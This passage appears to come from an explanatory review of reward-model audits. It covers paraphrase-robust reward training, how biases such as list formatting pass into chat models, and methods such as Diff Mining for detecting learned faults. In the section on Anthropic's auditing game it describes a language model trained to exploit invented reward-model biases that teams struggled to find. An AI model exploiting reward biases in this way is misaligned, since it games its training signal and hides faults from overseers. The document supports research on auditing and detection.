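Some of the other changes are less fair tests. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of correct code and "good" after every line of faulty code. Automatic paraphrases can also alter the meaning. The swapped formats avoid these problems because they don't change the mathematics.

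Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating of answer y, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets how strongly training penalizes a difference between the two scores. The table compares this model with one trained only on the first term.

| Section | Original RewardBench, standard | Original RewardBench, robust | After changes, standard | After changes, robust |
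|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The robust model was less accurate on the original benchmark in all four sections. After the changes, it was more accurate in every section except Safety.

### Do these faults reach the chat model?

Wu and colleagues then tested how the two reward models affected a policy's answers. They used each reward model for best-of-64 sampling, and also trained a policy to imitate the answers that reward model selected. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to compare the results. Answers produced with the robust reward model, which had lower RewardBench accuracy, won up to 59% of the comparisons with those produced with the standard one.

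Stricter control for answer length did not change the overall result. However, the Llama model that judged the answers had also written the paraphrases used to train the robust model, which could have favoured the robust model. The experiment did not use PPO, and it measured the benefit of general robustness rather than the harm from any one bias.

The other audits examine reward models but not the chat models trained with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RewardBench to check for wider effects and acknowledge that it is a coarse measure of how useful a reward model is in practice. Christian and colleagues write that it is unclear how the preferences they found interact with the base model and the KL penalty during RLHF. In a later paper, they state that differences in agency and communion carry over to chat models, but their evidence consists of reward scores and base-model probabilities.

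A simple calculation gives some idea of the possible size. Suppose a policy uses a list in 30% of its answers. In best-of-2 sampling, exactly one of the two answers has a list 42% of the time, and both do 9% of the time. If the reward model chooses the list in 89.5% of the mixed cases, the share of selected answers with a list is

0.09 + 0.42 × 0.895 = 47%

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a weaker preference for wordy answers, 60.1%. If 30% of the policy's answers were wordy, that preference would raise the share only to 34%. Both estimates assume that the policy's own answers differ in the same way as the rewritten pairs. Selecting from more answers would usually increase the effect.

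Nvidia's experiments and the RM-Bench test provide some direct evidence for length and formatting, but not for vagueness, identity groups or agency. Researchers could help fill this gap by training policies with the original and corrected reward models and comparing how often the bias appears.

### Looking for the bias in the chat model instead

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tested whether teams could find such faults in a language model that had learned to exploit invented reward-model biases. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, report that there were 52 of these biases and that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. The game shows that a learned fault can be hard to find in the finished model, but not how often ordinary RLHF passes on a fault, because the organizers taught the biases deliberately.

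Access to an earlier version of the model can help. Kocher and colleagues run both versions on ordinary web text and, at each position, calculate how much training raised the score of every possible next token. They then count which tokens appear most often among the largest increases. If a model was trained on documents about baking cakes, for example, the score for "cake" may rise even in text about something else.

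Without being given any hint of what to look for, this method found tokens related to about a third of the invented biases in models that had them. Some behaviours depended on the language of the prompt, and using text in several languages revealed more of these. An auditor who finds a related token still has to work out what the model does and when. With the reward model, an auditor could test each suspicion by scoring a pair of answers, but would still need a way to form the suspicion.

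### Which audits an API would have allowed

| Audit | What it needs | Is an API that returns reward scores enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert's growing sentence | 12 scores | Yes |
| Every one-token answer | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per prompt, and the list of tokens | Only with a very high limit |
| Longer answers with extreme scores | Gradients from the weights | No |
| Tracing values to the base model | Token probabilities from the base model | No |
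| Five edited features | 1,000 scores per reward model | Yes |
| RewardExplainer's proposals | Up to 2,400 scores for 300 pairs, plus more to train the explainer | Yes |
| Reworded benchmark | Scores for the original and changed answers | Yes |
| Correcting a bias | Weights that the auditor can retrain | No |
| Diff Mining | Token scores from the chat model before and after training | No |

A limit of 10,000 scores per researcher would rule out a full token search, but an auditor could still score all 263 agency and communion words on 38 prompts. That could be enough to detect the kind of difference found between Llama- and Gemma-based models. Explaining the difference required access to the base models, and measuring how long it lasted required training new reward models on known data.

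Diff Mining needs more access than most chatbot users get, though it does not need the model's parameters. The company would have to return scores for possible next tokens and keep the earlier version of the model available.

### Why closed reward models may differ

The audits cover a narrow range of reward models. The ten in the token search came from two families of base models and had at most 27 billion parameters. The four in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on a single dataset, so they may share faults that models trained on other data lack. That study also used only English prompts and single answers, although flattery may be a bigger problem in long conversations.

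Large companies probably have more preference data, which could weaken the values a closed reward model inherits from its base model. For Llama 2 alone, Meta collected many times the 100,000 comparisons that brought the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models close together. But companies may also use larger base models, and the difference between Llama and Gemma grew with size, so the inherited values could instead be stronger.

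Lambert assumed that Anthropic and Google had much better reward models than the one he tested. He may well have been right, but RewardBench scores barely changed when Bharadwaj and colleagues altered their reward models' biases, so high accuracy would not show whether a closed model has the same faults. A company could run the five-feature test on its own reward model with about 1,000 scores and publish the results without releasing the weights.
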